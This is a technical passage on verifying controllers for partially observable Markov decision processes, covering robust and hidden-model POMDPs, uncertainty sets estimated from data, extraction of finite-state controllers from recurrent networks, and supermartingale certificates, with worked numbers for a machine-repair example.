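Let d be the largest absolute entry of V′ − V. The first term on the right is at most γd, as in the earlier proof of uniqueness. In the second term, a share ε of the probability moves between pairs whose costs differ by at most c/(1 − γ), where c is the largest cost of one step and no cost is negative. Hence d ≤ γd + γεc/(1 − γ), and

d ≤ γε/(1 − γ)² × c.

For the machine this is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 4.5. The true change is 0.079.

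This result is known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain one reason why it is so loose. The proof allows the two models to drift apart by another ε at every step, so with ε = 0.05 it has misplaced the entire probability after twenty steps, and it goes on adding to the error after that. Lobel and Parr track how much the two distributions still overlap, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε per step. With equal step costs in both models, their bound is

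c/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or 3.1 for the machine. The improvement matters more for long horizons. With γ = 0.99, the old bound is 495, although no controller can cost more than 100, and the new one is 83.

Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve on this using only ε, γ and c. Their example has a state that lasts for ever in one model and leaks away with probability ε per step in the other, and the difference between the two values equals the bound. A better answer for the machine therefore has to use more information about the machine. The true change is a product of four numbers:

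0.9 × 0.05 × 0.222 × 7.93 = 0.079.

The third number is the extra future cost, under the old model, if the machine is broken after a step instead of working. The fourth is the occupancy of (working, Run) under the new model. The general bound uses 10 for both, as if a breakdown had the highest possible cost and the error affected every step. In reality the alarm usually catches a breakdown at once, so it is better to evaluate the controller over the whole set of models than to add a general margin to a single result.

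### Lists, parameters and intervals

The simplest set is a finite list. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of experts who disagree about how to model an endangered bird species. The models in their list share states, actions and observations, but everything else may differ, including the rewards. (The experts must then use the same scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the result.)

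Checking a fixed controller against a list of possible models requires solving one system of equations per model. If three experts put the machine's break probability at 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, the costs are 0.148, 0.182 and 0.214. The highest cost exceeds the limit, so the controller fails. Someone who considered the experts equally likely to be right would get an average cost of 0.181 and approve it. Bovy and colleagues, who assume no such weights, show that the list can be turned into a single POMDP in which the hidden state includes the model's identity and an opponent chooses the starting belief. Because a fixed controller's cost is linear in that belief, there is always a worst-case belief that assigns probability 1 to a single model.

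An unknown parameter can take any value in a continuous range, and the same parameter can appear in several rows of the matrix. The formula for cost(b), for example, has one parameter and rises with b, so checking the upper end of b's range is enough. With many parameters, the formulas become unwieldy and the worst combination is harder to find.

Intervals give each probability its own lower and upper limit. In 2015, Osogami, in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, studied POMDPs whose parameters are known only to lie in a given region, and later work often uses intervals for that region. The backward equations then contain a maximum:

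V(x) = c(x) + γ max Σ p(x′) V(x′),

where p ranges over the allowed distributions from pair x. The maximum is easy to find. Give each next pair its lowest allowed probability, then hand out the rest, starting with the most expensive pair. Repeated substitution still converges, because the factor γ still shrinks any difference between two candidate solutions.

For the machine, with all other probabilities as before, this gives:

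| What may vary | Range | Highest expected cost | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break probability | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.198 | met |
| Probability of an alarm if broken | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.239 | exceeded |
| Probability of a false alarm | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.190 | met |
| All three | as above | 0.272 | exceeded |

The worst case is the lowest false-alarm rate. A needless repair reduces production but adds no monetary cost under this limit, and the machine cannot break during it, so fewer false alarms make the controller more expensive.

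Certificates carry over with little extra work. The vector with 0.199 for (working, Run), 1.376 for (broken, Run) and 0.1775 for both repair pairs passes the check c + γPx ≤ x for b = 0.09 and for b = 0.11. Each row is linear in b, so the vector also passes for every value in between. Those few multiplications prove a cost of at most 0.199 for infinitely many models. (Supermartingale certificates can extend the idea to parametric models with infinite state spaces.)

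When only the observation probabilities are uncertain, the intervals should go on those probabilities rather than on the product chain's transitions. If the break probability is known to be 0.1 and only the two alarm probabilities vary, the product chain moves from (working, Run) to (broken, Run) with a probability between 0.015 and 0.025, and to (broken, Repair) with one between 0.075 and 0.085. Treating these as separate intervals allows 0.025 and 0.085 together, which would mean a break probability of 0.11. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* avoids this by splitting each step in two: the state changes with its known probabilities, and then the observation arrives with probabilities given by intervals. Each half-step has a discount factor of √γ, so a full step is still discounted by γ.

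### Fixed once, or free to change at every step

A set of possible models doesn't specify whether the environment follows one of them throughout or switches between them. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability. Wind also makes it drift, but with a probability that changes during the flight.

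If the agent sees the state, it often does not matter whether the environment is fixed or may change. The worst case is the same when each state and action has its own probability intervals and there is a discount or a fixed number of steps. The agent needs no memory, so an opponent who has picked the worst probabilities for a state has no reason to pick others on the next visit. But an agent with memory can visit the same state in different controller nodes, and the worst probabilities for one node may be harmless or even helpful in another. Bovy and colleagues construct a small example in which the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if the environment is fixed and 65½ if it may change.

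That gap is small, but it can determine whether a controller passes. In the robustness analysis mentioned above, a rover must choose between a sandy corridor and a longer, safe route. It can cross the sand if the grains are either large and smooth or small and angular. The rover measures size first and then texture, and enters the corridor if the two readings indicate passable sand.

Suppose that the sand is in fact large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. Some invented accuracies make the point. The size reading is correct with probability 0.8, and the texture reading with a probability t that lies somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. The rover enters the corridor if exactly one reading is wrong, which has probability

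0.8 (1 − t) + 0.2 t.

If t is fixed, the probability of getting stuck is highest at t = 0.7, where it is 0.38. If t may depend on what happened before, the worst case is t = 0.7 after a correct size reading and t = 0.9 after a wrong one, because a second error would then keep the rover from getting stuck. The probability of getting stuck is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. With a limit of 0.4, the controller passes if t is fixed but fails if t may depend on what happened before.

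The less restricted opponent is easier to compute with. For a finite-state controller, the worst errors need to depend only on the current node, so the calculation takes polynomial time. Requiring the same error in every node ties the rows of the matrix together, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists for that problem unless P = NP. The known upper bound on the time is exponential in the number of parameters. A designer can therefore start with the changing environment. If the controller passes, it also passes for every fixed environment in the set. If it fails and the worst probabilities are the same in every node, they describe a fixed environment in which the controller also fails. In the machine example, the worst probabilities are the same in every node, so both readings give the same numbers in the table above.

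The analysis can also start from the limit and compute how large an error the controller tolerates. Widening the error range never improves the worst case, so bisection can find the largest range that still meets the limit. If both of the machine's alarm probabilities may be off by the same amount, the controller tolerates an error of about 1.4 percentage points. This number is useful to whoever buys or calibrates the alarm. The implementations compute approximate values and handle problems with tens of thousands of states.

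For a fixed controller, finding the worst environment is a decision problem in which an opponent chooses how the environment behaves. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) applies this view to infinite state spaces and estimates the opponent's values from samples. *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy et al., 2025) evaluates policies by solving an equivalent Markov decision process and presents three benchmarks for which simple assumptions about the opponent are not enough to find an optimal policy. Testing a controller against a few models that look bad can therefore miss the worst one.

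### More than 100,000 environments at once

Solving one system of equations per model is impractical when the list of models is very long. If each combination of answers to seventeen yes-or-no questions about an environment is a separate model, the list has 131,072 models. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to evaluate a controller on lists of this size. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. One of them is the real environment and stays fixed, but the agent is not told which.

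Their introductory example is a robot on a small grid that must reach an exit while avoiding an obstacle in one of three possible positions. The robot cannot see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller optimized for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average in some other position. A robust controller with just two nodes has at most about a 2 percent chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three positions. The robot uses its memory to work out which environment it is in.

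Most of the models are the same in most respects, and the evaluation takes advantage of this. For each state and action, it merges the models that have the same transition probabilities and rewards there. If the obstacle is far away, for example, moving right has the same effect in every model. A state next to a possible obstacle might need only two variants of "move right", one with a collision and one without, even if thousands of models are on the list.

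Combining the merged model with the controller produces a decision process over pairs of state and node, in which the controller picks the action and an opponent picks the variant. An opponent that chooses freely could mix several models, for example by placing an obstacle in a cell on one visit and removing it on the next, so the result is only a bound on the true worst case. The verification tool PAYNT searches this compact process for the worst choice that corresponds to a single model. It splits the set of models where the choices conflict and discards any part that, according to its bound, cannot contain the worst case. The answer is exact for the entire list, and most models never need their own calculation.

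Galesloot and colleagues use the evaluation inside a search. The search finds the worst environment for the current controller, adjusts the controller's probabilities for ten rounds to improve its performance there, and then repeats both steps. Improving performance in one environment can worsen it in another, so the method keeps the best controller found so far. The method is not guaranteed to find the best possible controller, but the reported worst-case value is reliable because it comes from the evaluation.

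One of the test problems, Obstacles(8,5), is an eight-by-eight grid with five obstacles in unknown positions, which gives about 12,000 environments with 380 states each. The rival methods could not handle the full set, so they trained on ten environments. In one run, the worst-case rewards were as follows, with higher values being better:

| Training | Worst of the ten | Worst of all 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
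| Separately on each of the ten, best controller kept | −180 | −284 |
| On a random draw from the ten | −173 | −230 |
| On the worst of the ten | −149 | −220 |
| On the worst of all 12,000 | not reported | −206 |

Every controller did much worse on the full set than on its ten training environments. A designer who had checked only those ten would have reported −149 for a controller whose guaranteed value is −220. Even the best result, −206, is poor. If the penalty for a collision is 100, as in the introductory example, that value means roughly two collisions on average in the worst environment, so an exact evaluation can show that a controller is unfit for use.

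The largest problem, a device that switches between power modes, has about 131,000 environments with 737 states each. Over ten repetitions, the best rival method reached only 64 percent of the new method's worst-case value. On this problem, choosing a random environment in each round instead of the worst one also gave much poorer and less stable results. On a smaller problem of scheduling network traffic, with 140 environments, some simpler methods did slightly better, probably because a sample of ten already contained the important cases.

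Galesloot notes in *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (AIhub, 2025) that all of these results come from simulations with discrete states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Kurečka and Galesloot, 2026) applies the same idea to controllers extracted from trained networks.

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method of this kind for probabilities given as intervals. It also alternates between finding a controller and finding that controller's worst environment, but it lets the probabilities change at every step. That assumption can be much too cautious for a list of fixed environments.

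### From data to a set of models

So far the ranges have come from nowhere in particular. Data can supply them. Suppose that engineers run working machines, open the housing after each step and count the breakdowns. Hoeffding's inequality states that after n such steps, the observed share differs from the true probability by more than

√( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

with probability at most α. With α = 0.05, the range around the observed share contains the true break probability with 95 percent confidence. If the engineers observe a share of 0.1, the upper end must stay below 1/9 for the controller to pass, which takes about 15,000 steps. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious for probabilities far from one half, and an exact binomial interval would need only about 3,000.

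The engineers must estimate the alarm probabilities too. To have 95 percent confidence in all three ranges at once, they can split the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the ranges. The controller then passes if each range extends no more than 0.6 percentage points either side of its estimate (0.1, 0.8 and 0.1). By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 64,000 observations for each probability. The observations used to estimate the alarm's response to a broken machine must all be of broken machines. Under the repairing controller, only about one step in ten ends with a broken machine, so the engineers would need about 640,000 steps unless they broke machines on purpose.

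The set contains the true model with 95 percent confidence, and the expected cost is at most 0.2 for every model in the set. As with intervals from simulation, up to one data set in twenty may give a set that excludes the true model, and the exact evaluation that follows cannot detect this.

Ordinary operating logs are a poor substitute for such tests because they record alarms and actions but not the machine's hidden condition. They also reflect the decisions of whoever ran the machine. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning (2022)* gives a version of the simulation lemma that divides the error into the error of the learned model and the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. If operators always stopped at the first alarm, their logs contain few steps in which the machine ran while broken. A controller that waits for a second alarm would spend much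 more time running a broken machine, where the estimates are weakest.

### Errors outside the set

More data narrows the ranges but does not add anything that the model leaves out. In the interval models of the 2024 paper by Galesloot and colleagues, a transition with probability 0 keeps probability 0 in every model in the set. The robustness analysis for observations similarly assumes that no new observations occur, and a controller may have no rule for one that does.

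Suppose the alarm can fail, with probability 0.001 per step, and then stays silent forever. The model has no state for this. After the alarm fails, the controller never orders another repair, so the machine runs broken indefinitely after its next breakdown. With the extra state included, the expected cost from the start is 0.227 instead of 0.182, so even this rare fault pushes the cost over the limit. The linear equations can easily handle the extra state, but only if the modeller has thought to include it.

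A wrong observation model can do more damage. The machine's model treats each alarm reading from a broken machine as an independent draw, so a breakdown that the alarm misses has an 80 percent chance of being detected at the next step. Suppose instead that the alarm always reports four of five equally common kinds of breakdown and never reports the fifth. Engineers who break machines on purpose and read the alarm once on each will find a detection rate of 80 percent, which matches the model. But the true expected cost is 1.335, more than six times the limit. To find the error, the engineers would have to read the alarm repeatedly on the same broken machine.

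Finally, the environment may react to the agent. Workers who lose a bonus whenever production stops may start to muffle the alarm once the new controller is in use, and data collected before then would not show this. The reward that can be guaranteed also depends on what the opponent knows. In a second example by Bovy and colleagues, an opponent sets one probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent's best guaranteed reward is 150 if the opponent must choose before seeing the agent's action, and 30 if the opponent can choose afterwards. Rasouli and Saghafian show that a random policy has no advantage over a deterministic one against an opponent with perfect information about the agent's actions. A worst-case calculation over a changing environment covers such reactions as long as they stay within the assumed ranges and the opponent can choose after seeing the agent's action. If the assumed range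 is 0.75 to 0.85, the calculation does not cover a muffled alarm that catches 30 percent of breakdowns.

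## Turning a trained network into a finite controller that can be checked

The linear equations require a controller with a finite list of nodes, which most learned agents lack. Learned policies for partially observable tasks are usually recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a vector h of real numbers. When an observation z arrives, the network replaces h with h′ = f(h, z), where f is a formula with thousands of trained weights. A second formula turns h′ into a probability for each action.

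These two formulas serve as a controller's update rule and action rule, so the network differs from a finite controller only in lacking a short list of nodes. If such a network ran the machine with the unreliable alarm, its memory vector could take a different value for every sequence of alarms and silences. The product chain can then have infinitely many pairs of machine condition and memory vector, which makes the system of equations infinite too.

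With a discount factor, brute force still works in principle, because late steps add little to the total cost. With γ = 0.9, following every history for 88 steps gives the machine's expected cost to within 0.001. But with two possible observations per step, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ histories of that length.

### What can be decided about recurrent networks

Without a discount or a time limit, some questions about these networks have no general method of solution. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies networks that receive no observations and repeatedly apply the same formula to their own output. The layers are at most four units wide, and each unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise (a ReLU unit). Even so, for any computer program there is such a network that reproduces it step by step. The network stores the program's working memory, a string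 of zeros and ones, as a single real number whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3.

No algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever halts, so none can tell for every such network whether its memory ever enters a given region. A limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable but still hard. It is NP-complete if the limit is written in tally marks, and NEXP-complete, which is provably harder, if it is written in binary. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that a similar problem is undecidable for networks that control another system, even if that system is trivial, all weights are whole numbers and there is only one starting state.

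These proofs need numbers of unlimited precision. A 32-bit number can store at most sixteen base-4 digits, so it cannot hold a program's growing memory. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network with D memory numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) had already proved that two common kinds of finite-precision recurrent network are exactly as powerful as finite automata.

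A network on a real computer is therefore a finite-state controller after all, and the exact method applies to it in principle. The trouble is the number of nodes. A single 32-bit number already allows 4.3 billion, and a modest memory of 32 such numbers allows 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. Only the values that can actually occur matter, but finding out which ones do is a hard problem in itself. (For transformers, the architecture of most language models, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the network.)

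All of this concerns the worst case, and people don't normally train networks to imitate arbitrary programs. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that many trained networks use their memory to keep track of a few discrete facts. If so, a small finite-state controller could do nearly the same job. Building such a controller from a trained network is called extraction.

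### Rounding the memory

Koul and colleagues extract a controller by forcing the memory through a narrow, rounded code, which they call a quantized bottleneck:

1. Run the trained network in its environment and record its memory vectors.
2. Train a second, small network to compress each vector into B numbers, round each of them to −1, 0 or 1, and reconstruct the original vector from the result.
3. Insert this second network into the first, so that the memory passes through the rounded code at every step.
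4. If performance drops, train the combined network to reproduce the original action probabilities.
5. Run the combined network and record which code follows which after each observation. The codes become the nodes, and the records become the update rule.
6. Merge nodes that behave identically, using a standard algorithm.

Rounding interferes with training because a small change in the input usually leaves the rounded output unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Koul and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding when they compute the gradient. If the observations are images, a second bottleneck reduces them to a finite set of symbols.

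They tried the method on six Atari games. For each game, the table shows the best-scoring of four bottleneck sizes, with ties broken by the fewest final nodes.

| Game | Network's score | Score after extraction | Nodes before merging | Nodes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
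| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 |

The Pong controller needs no memory, because each observation symbol leads to the same node from every node. The Bowling controller ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of moves that ends in a loop. Neither fact is obvious from watching the networks play.

The loss in Breakout occurs after the first board is cleared, when the player has to press the fire button to continue. The network does this, but the extracted version does not, and the game times out. Koul and colleagues traced the failure to poor reconstruction of the memory in rare parts of the game, which occurred even though they had added random moves to the recorded runs to make them more varied.

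These scores come from playing the games, so nothing here is verified yet. The update rule is also incomplete, because it contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded runs. A product chain needs a next node for every observation with positive probability.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, connected extraction to exact verification. Their environments are POMDPs with known probabilities and a finite set of observations, so only the memory needs a bottleneck. If the bottleneck has B numbers, each rounded to one of three values, the controller can have up to 3ᴮ nodes, which is 27 for B = 3 and 59,049 for B = 10. The controllers in their experiments had only 2 to 16 nodes.

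### Merging histories and fixing the number of nodes

Other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, not its memory vector. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) learn a finite automaton by querying the network, then check the automaton instead of the network. The property being checked guides the learning, which helps to find short counterexamples quickly. Each counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on the same input. However, the network may still violate the property even if the automaton satisfies it.

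An algorithm called Alergia applies a similar idea to controllers. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree, with one branch for each history, and merges two nodes if the network's behaviour after them looks statistically the same. For example, if a network running the machine acts the same way after "alarm, silence" as after "silence", these two histories become one node. If the network behaves like some finite-state controller, Alergia finds an equivalent one in the limit of unlimited data. With limited data, the number of nodes depends on the sample and is hard to control.

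Hudák and colleagues, who use Alergia in their system LEXPOP, also developed an alternative in which the designer sets the maximum number of nodes. They train a surrogate network to imitate the original, but the surrogate's memory can only be a choice among, say, three nodes. Picking a single node from the start would block training just as rounding does, so the surrogate begins with soft mixtures of nodes that become sharper as training goes on. After training, a program runs the surrogate on every combination of node and observation and records the probabilities of each action and each next node.

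This fills the whole table, including combinations that never occurred in the data. The entries for those combinations are guesses, and some may be bad. But they are part of the controller, so the exact evaluation includes any harm they cause.

### Checking the result and going back to the network

Once the table is complete, the network is no longer needed, and a model checker evaluates the product chain as it would for any other controller. If the controller misses its target, either the network is poor or the extraction lost part of the network's behavior, and these problems need different fixes.

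Carr and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that cannot tell three states apart and has to reach a goal with probability 0.9. A controller with one node always moves up and succeeds with probability 1/3. The model checker returns the pairs of state and node from which success is too unlikely. This set serves as a counterexample, and the method looks at how the controller acts there. If its action probabilities are nearly equal, the network is probably guessing in situations that its training hardly covered, and it gets more training data from them. If the controller is sure of its choice, as it is here, the method adds memory. A second node lets the agent alternate between up and down, and it then meets the requirement. (One passage of the paper gives the rule the other way round, but the worked example and the rest of the text agree on this version.)

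The new training data come from running a policy that can see the true state, starting from the critical states. These demonstrations don't show how to gather information, because an agent that sees the true state never needs to. The problem appeared in earlier work, *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019). In one of its test problems, a robot can check whether a rock is valuable before collecting it. The demonstrations never included that check, and the resulting controllers earned less than those of a standard solver.

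In the 2019 version, the designer also wrote the update rule by hand, for example "go to the next node whenever an observation repeats", and the network supplied only the actions. Extracting the update rule as well gave much better results on bigger problems. On a 25-by-25 grid, a 24-node controller with the handmade rule had an expected cost of 531, while a 16-node extracted controller had an expected cost of 35.3. On the largest problem, which had about 160,000 states, the extracted controller completed its task with probability 0.98.

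The 2020 paper's claim that its controllers are within 2 percent of the optimum is roughly right for the smallest mazes and grids. On the largest ones that a near-optimal solver could still handle, the extracted controllers cost 9 and 10 percent more than the solver's.

### LEXPOP: from reinforcement learning to a verified controller

LEXPOP trains the network without demonstrations, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and 256 parallel simulations. The network's memory is a layer of 32 units. Training takes about 23 minutes on a laptop-class processor. The two extraction methods then use the same set of about a million recorded steps and take two to eight minutes.

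Training uses a discount factor and artificial bonuses for reaching the goal, neither of which is part of the actual task. They do not affect the guarantee, because the model checker Storm evaluates the finished controller on the original model with the original rewards.

Hudák and colleagues compared the results on seven models with those of SAYNT, a leading solver that explores beliefs and searches for controllers directly. SAYNT had 30 minutes per model. The other columns are averages over the middle half of ten training runs. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are probabilities of reaching a goal.

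| Model | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Controller, merged histories | Controller, surrogate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
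| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On the five larger models, both kinds of extracted controller clearly beat SAYNT, which barely improved on a memoryless policy. On rocks-16, SAYNT beat both by a wide margin. That model is small enough for a solver to make full use of the exact probabilities. The trained networks were also much worse than SAYNT, so better extraction would not have helped.

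The surrogate controllers have three nodes in every row, but three was the maximum that Hudák and colleagues allowed, so the uniform size is not a finding about the tasks. The controllers from merged histories have between 4 and 20 nodes and do no better. With three nodes, the product chain for the drone model has at most about 1.6 million pairs, which a model checker can easily handle.

The controller's 0.58 on the drone model is calculated from the model, while the network's 0.61 is an estimate from 512 parallel simulations of 600 steps each, in which a run that had not reached the goal by the end counted as a failure. For a single network, 512 completed runs leave a margin of about 0.04 either way at 95 percent confidence, which is more than the difference between the two values. Averaging over several training runs narrows that margin, and the surrogate controller's value is slightly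 below the network's in all seven rows, so the loss is probably real. Part of the loss may arise because the simulator replaced forbidden actions with random allowed ones during training, whereas the data for extraction came from a version of the network that could choose only allowed actions.

LEXPOP also handles hidden-model POMDPs, the long lists of possible environments from the previous section. It trains the network on a few environments, extracts a controller, finds the environment on the list where that controller does worst, adds it to the training set and repeats. It runs the most simulations on the most recently added environments. The table compares the surrogate controllers with those from Galesloot and colleagues' 2025 method, which adjusts a controller's probabilities directly. Each value is for the worst environment on the list.

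| Problem | Environments | States in each | Direct method | LEXPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205 | −218 |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228 | −171 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,114 | −87 |

The direct method is better on the small problems and much worse on the large ones. In the last two rows it was so slow that Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to a single node, so the comparison there is partly between a policy without memory and one with several nodes.

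Extraction loses more here than on single models, because the memory has to track both the hidden state and the unknown environment. On avoid-large, the gap between network and controller widened as the network got better. To find the reason, Hudák and colleagues trained the same surrogate with ordinary real-valued memory instead of at most ten nodes. This version, which nobody can check exactly, matched the original network on the same environments, so the gap came from the limited memory rather than the imitation training.

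### The certificate covers the controller

The exact values in these experiments apply to the extracted controllers, not to the networks. Carr and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that a guarantee for the extracted strategy does not carry over directly to the network it came from. The simplest response is to deploy the controller and use the network only to search for it. On the drone model, this reduces success by about three percentage points.

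Some users may still prefer the network because it performs better or accepts camera images, which the controller's finite list of observations leaves out. In that case, the controller's certificate is useful only with a bound on how far the network can depart from the controller.

Such a bound is not hard to derive. Let ε be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the network and those of the controller, over all histories that can occur. The difference is again measured in total variation. Now imagine both running in the same model with the same random numbers. As long as their histories are identical, we can arrange the draws so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that they have agreed at every step from 0 to t is then at least (1 − ε)ᵗ⁺¹. While they agree, they incur the same costs, and afterwards the costs differ by at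 most c per step, where c is again the largest cost of one step. The expected discounted costs therefore differ by at most

Σₜ γᵗ c (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ⁺¹) = cε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

For small ε this is close to cε/(1 − γ)². *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves a bound with the same dependence on the discount factor for imitation learning, where one policy learns to copy another. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows with an example that the square is unavoidable in the worst case.

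For the machine, the repairing controller's expected cost is only 0.018 below its limit. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the bound therefore requires ε to be at most 0.00018, so after every possible history the network would have to match the controller in all but about one choice in 5,500.

As with errors in the model, a calculation for the specific machine gives a much larger tolerance. It treats deviations as the choices of an opponent who may replace the controller's action with probability ε at every step. Repairing the machine when the controller would run it only lowers this cost, so the worst-case opponent only replaces Repair with Run. Solving the four equations with this change shows that the cost stays within 0.2 up to ε = 0.02, about 110 times the earlier tolerance.

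### Why sampled agreement is not enough

Either way, someone has to know ε, and no general method can compute it. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent ReLU network that assigns probabilities to strings, whether a given probabilistic automaton assigns the same probabilities. The distance between the network and the automaton is therefore not computable in general. Restricting the comparison to a finite set of strings makes it computable, but it can still take exponential time.

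In practice, people compare the network and the controller on recorded runs, which leaves out histories that did not occur in those runs. Suppose a network acts like the repairing controller until the alarm has sounded three times in a row, and from then on runs the machine whatever happens. Its expected cost is 0.233, which is over the limit. If each run has a 10 percent chance of ending after every step, the two policies disagree in only 1.1 percent of runs, so a sample of a hundred recorded runs would contain no disagreement about one time in three. Yet ε is 1, because after three alarms in a row the network and the controller make opposite choices with certainty. In Breakout, the controller's failure to press the fire button was a disagreement of this kind.

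More runs help, but the guarantee they give is statistical. If p is the probability that a run contains any disagreement, the expected costs differ by at most 10p, since the costs are equal before the first disagreement and the rest of a run costs at most 10 on average. This difference stays within the machine's margin of 0.018 if p is below 0.18 percent, which about 1,650 fresh runs without a single disagreement would establish with 95 percent confidence. Showing the same from the network's costs alone would take about 450,000 runs by Hoeffding's inequality, even if those costs averaged exactly 0.182. A verified controller can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed to test the network. However, this method requires perfect agreement in the test runs, which a three-node imitation of a complicated network will rarely achieve.

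### Networks that provably forget

A bound on every history is possible if the effect of old observations on the network's memory fades at a guaranteed rate. Suppose that, for every observation, the update f reduces the distance between any two memory vectors to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ < 1. If two histories share their last k observations, the memories they lead to are at most ρᵏD apart, where D is the largest distance between any two possible memories. The distant past then has almost no influence on the next action. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) uses this kind of argument to prove that such networks are close to ones that use only a fixed window of recent inputs.

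A designer can build a network whose memory forgets its starting value exponentially fast. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee this and constructs a version of the GRU, a widely used recurrent network, that meets them. In a simpler network, each memory number decays at a rate α and feeds back into itself with a weight λ through a function that levels off for large inputs. This network meets the condition if α is at least |λ| + 1.

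For a network of this kind, the windows can serve as controller nodes. Let ρ = 0.5 and D = 2, and suppose the action probabilities never differ by more than the distance between the memories. Windows of seven observations then give ε = 2 × 0.5⁷, or about 0.016. With two possible observations, there are 128 such windows, plus 127 shorter ones for the first steps, so the product chain for the machine has at most 510 pairs. The designer computes this controller's worst expected cost when an opponent may change its action with probability 0.016 at each step. If that cost is within the limit, the original network meets the limit too, and the check requires no sampling.

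The assumption about action probabilities excludes networks that always take the highest-scoring action, because a tiny change in memory can change which action they choose. Forgetting is also a drawback, because a network that forgets soon loses any finding that later observations do not repeat, such as the crack in the earlier inspection example.

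## Proving bounds for a network without simplifying it

For a finite chain, a vector x with c + γPx ≤ x proves a bound on the expected cost from every pair. A network's memory makes the list of pairs infinite, and extraction gets around this by replacing the network with something smaller. The alternative is to keep the network and replace the vector with a function V, which gives a number for every point of a continuous state space. The condition becomes

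V(s) ≥ c(s) + γ E[V(s′)] for every state s,

where s′ is the random next state. Applying the inequality n times shows that V(s) is at least the expected discounted cost of the first n steps plus γⁿ times the expected value of V after them. If V is never negative, we can drop that last term, so V(s) is an upper bound on the expected cost however long the run lasts. The proof is about as short as the one for a vector, but there are now infinitely many inequalities to check.

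### The chance of ever reaching a bad state

To bound a failure probability, V needs three properties:

- V(s) ≥ 0 in every state,
- V(s) ≥ 1 in every bad state,
- E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) in every other state in which the run continues.

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, so V is a supermartingale certificate. Control engineers often call such a function a barrier certificate.

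To derive the bound, we stop each run as soon as it enters a bad state. The expected value of V then never rises, so after n steps it is at most V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. V is at least 1 in runs that have failed by step n and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is also at least the probability of having failed by step n. That probability is therefore at most V(s₀) for every n, and so is the probability of ever failing.

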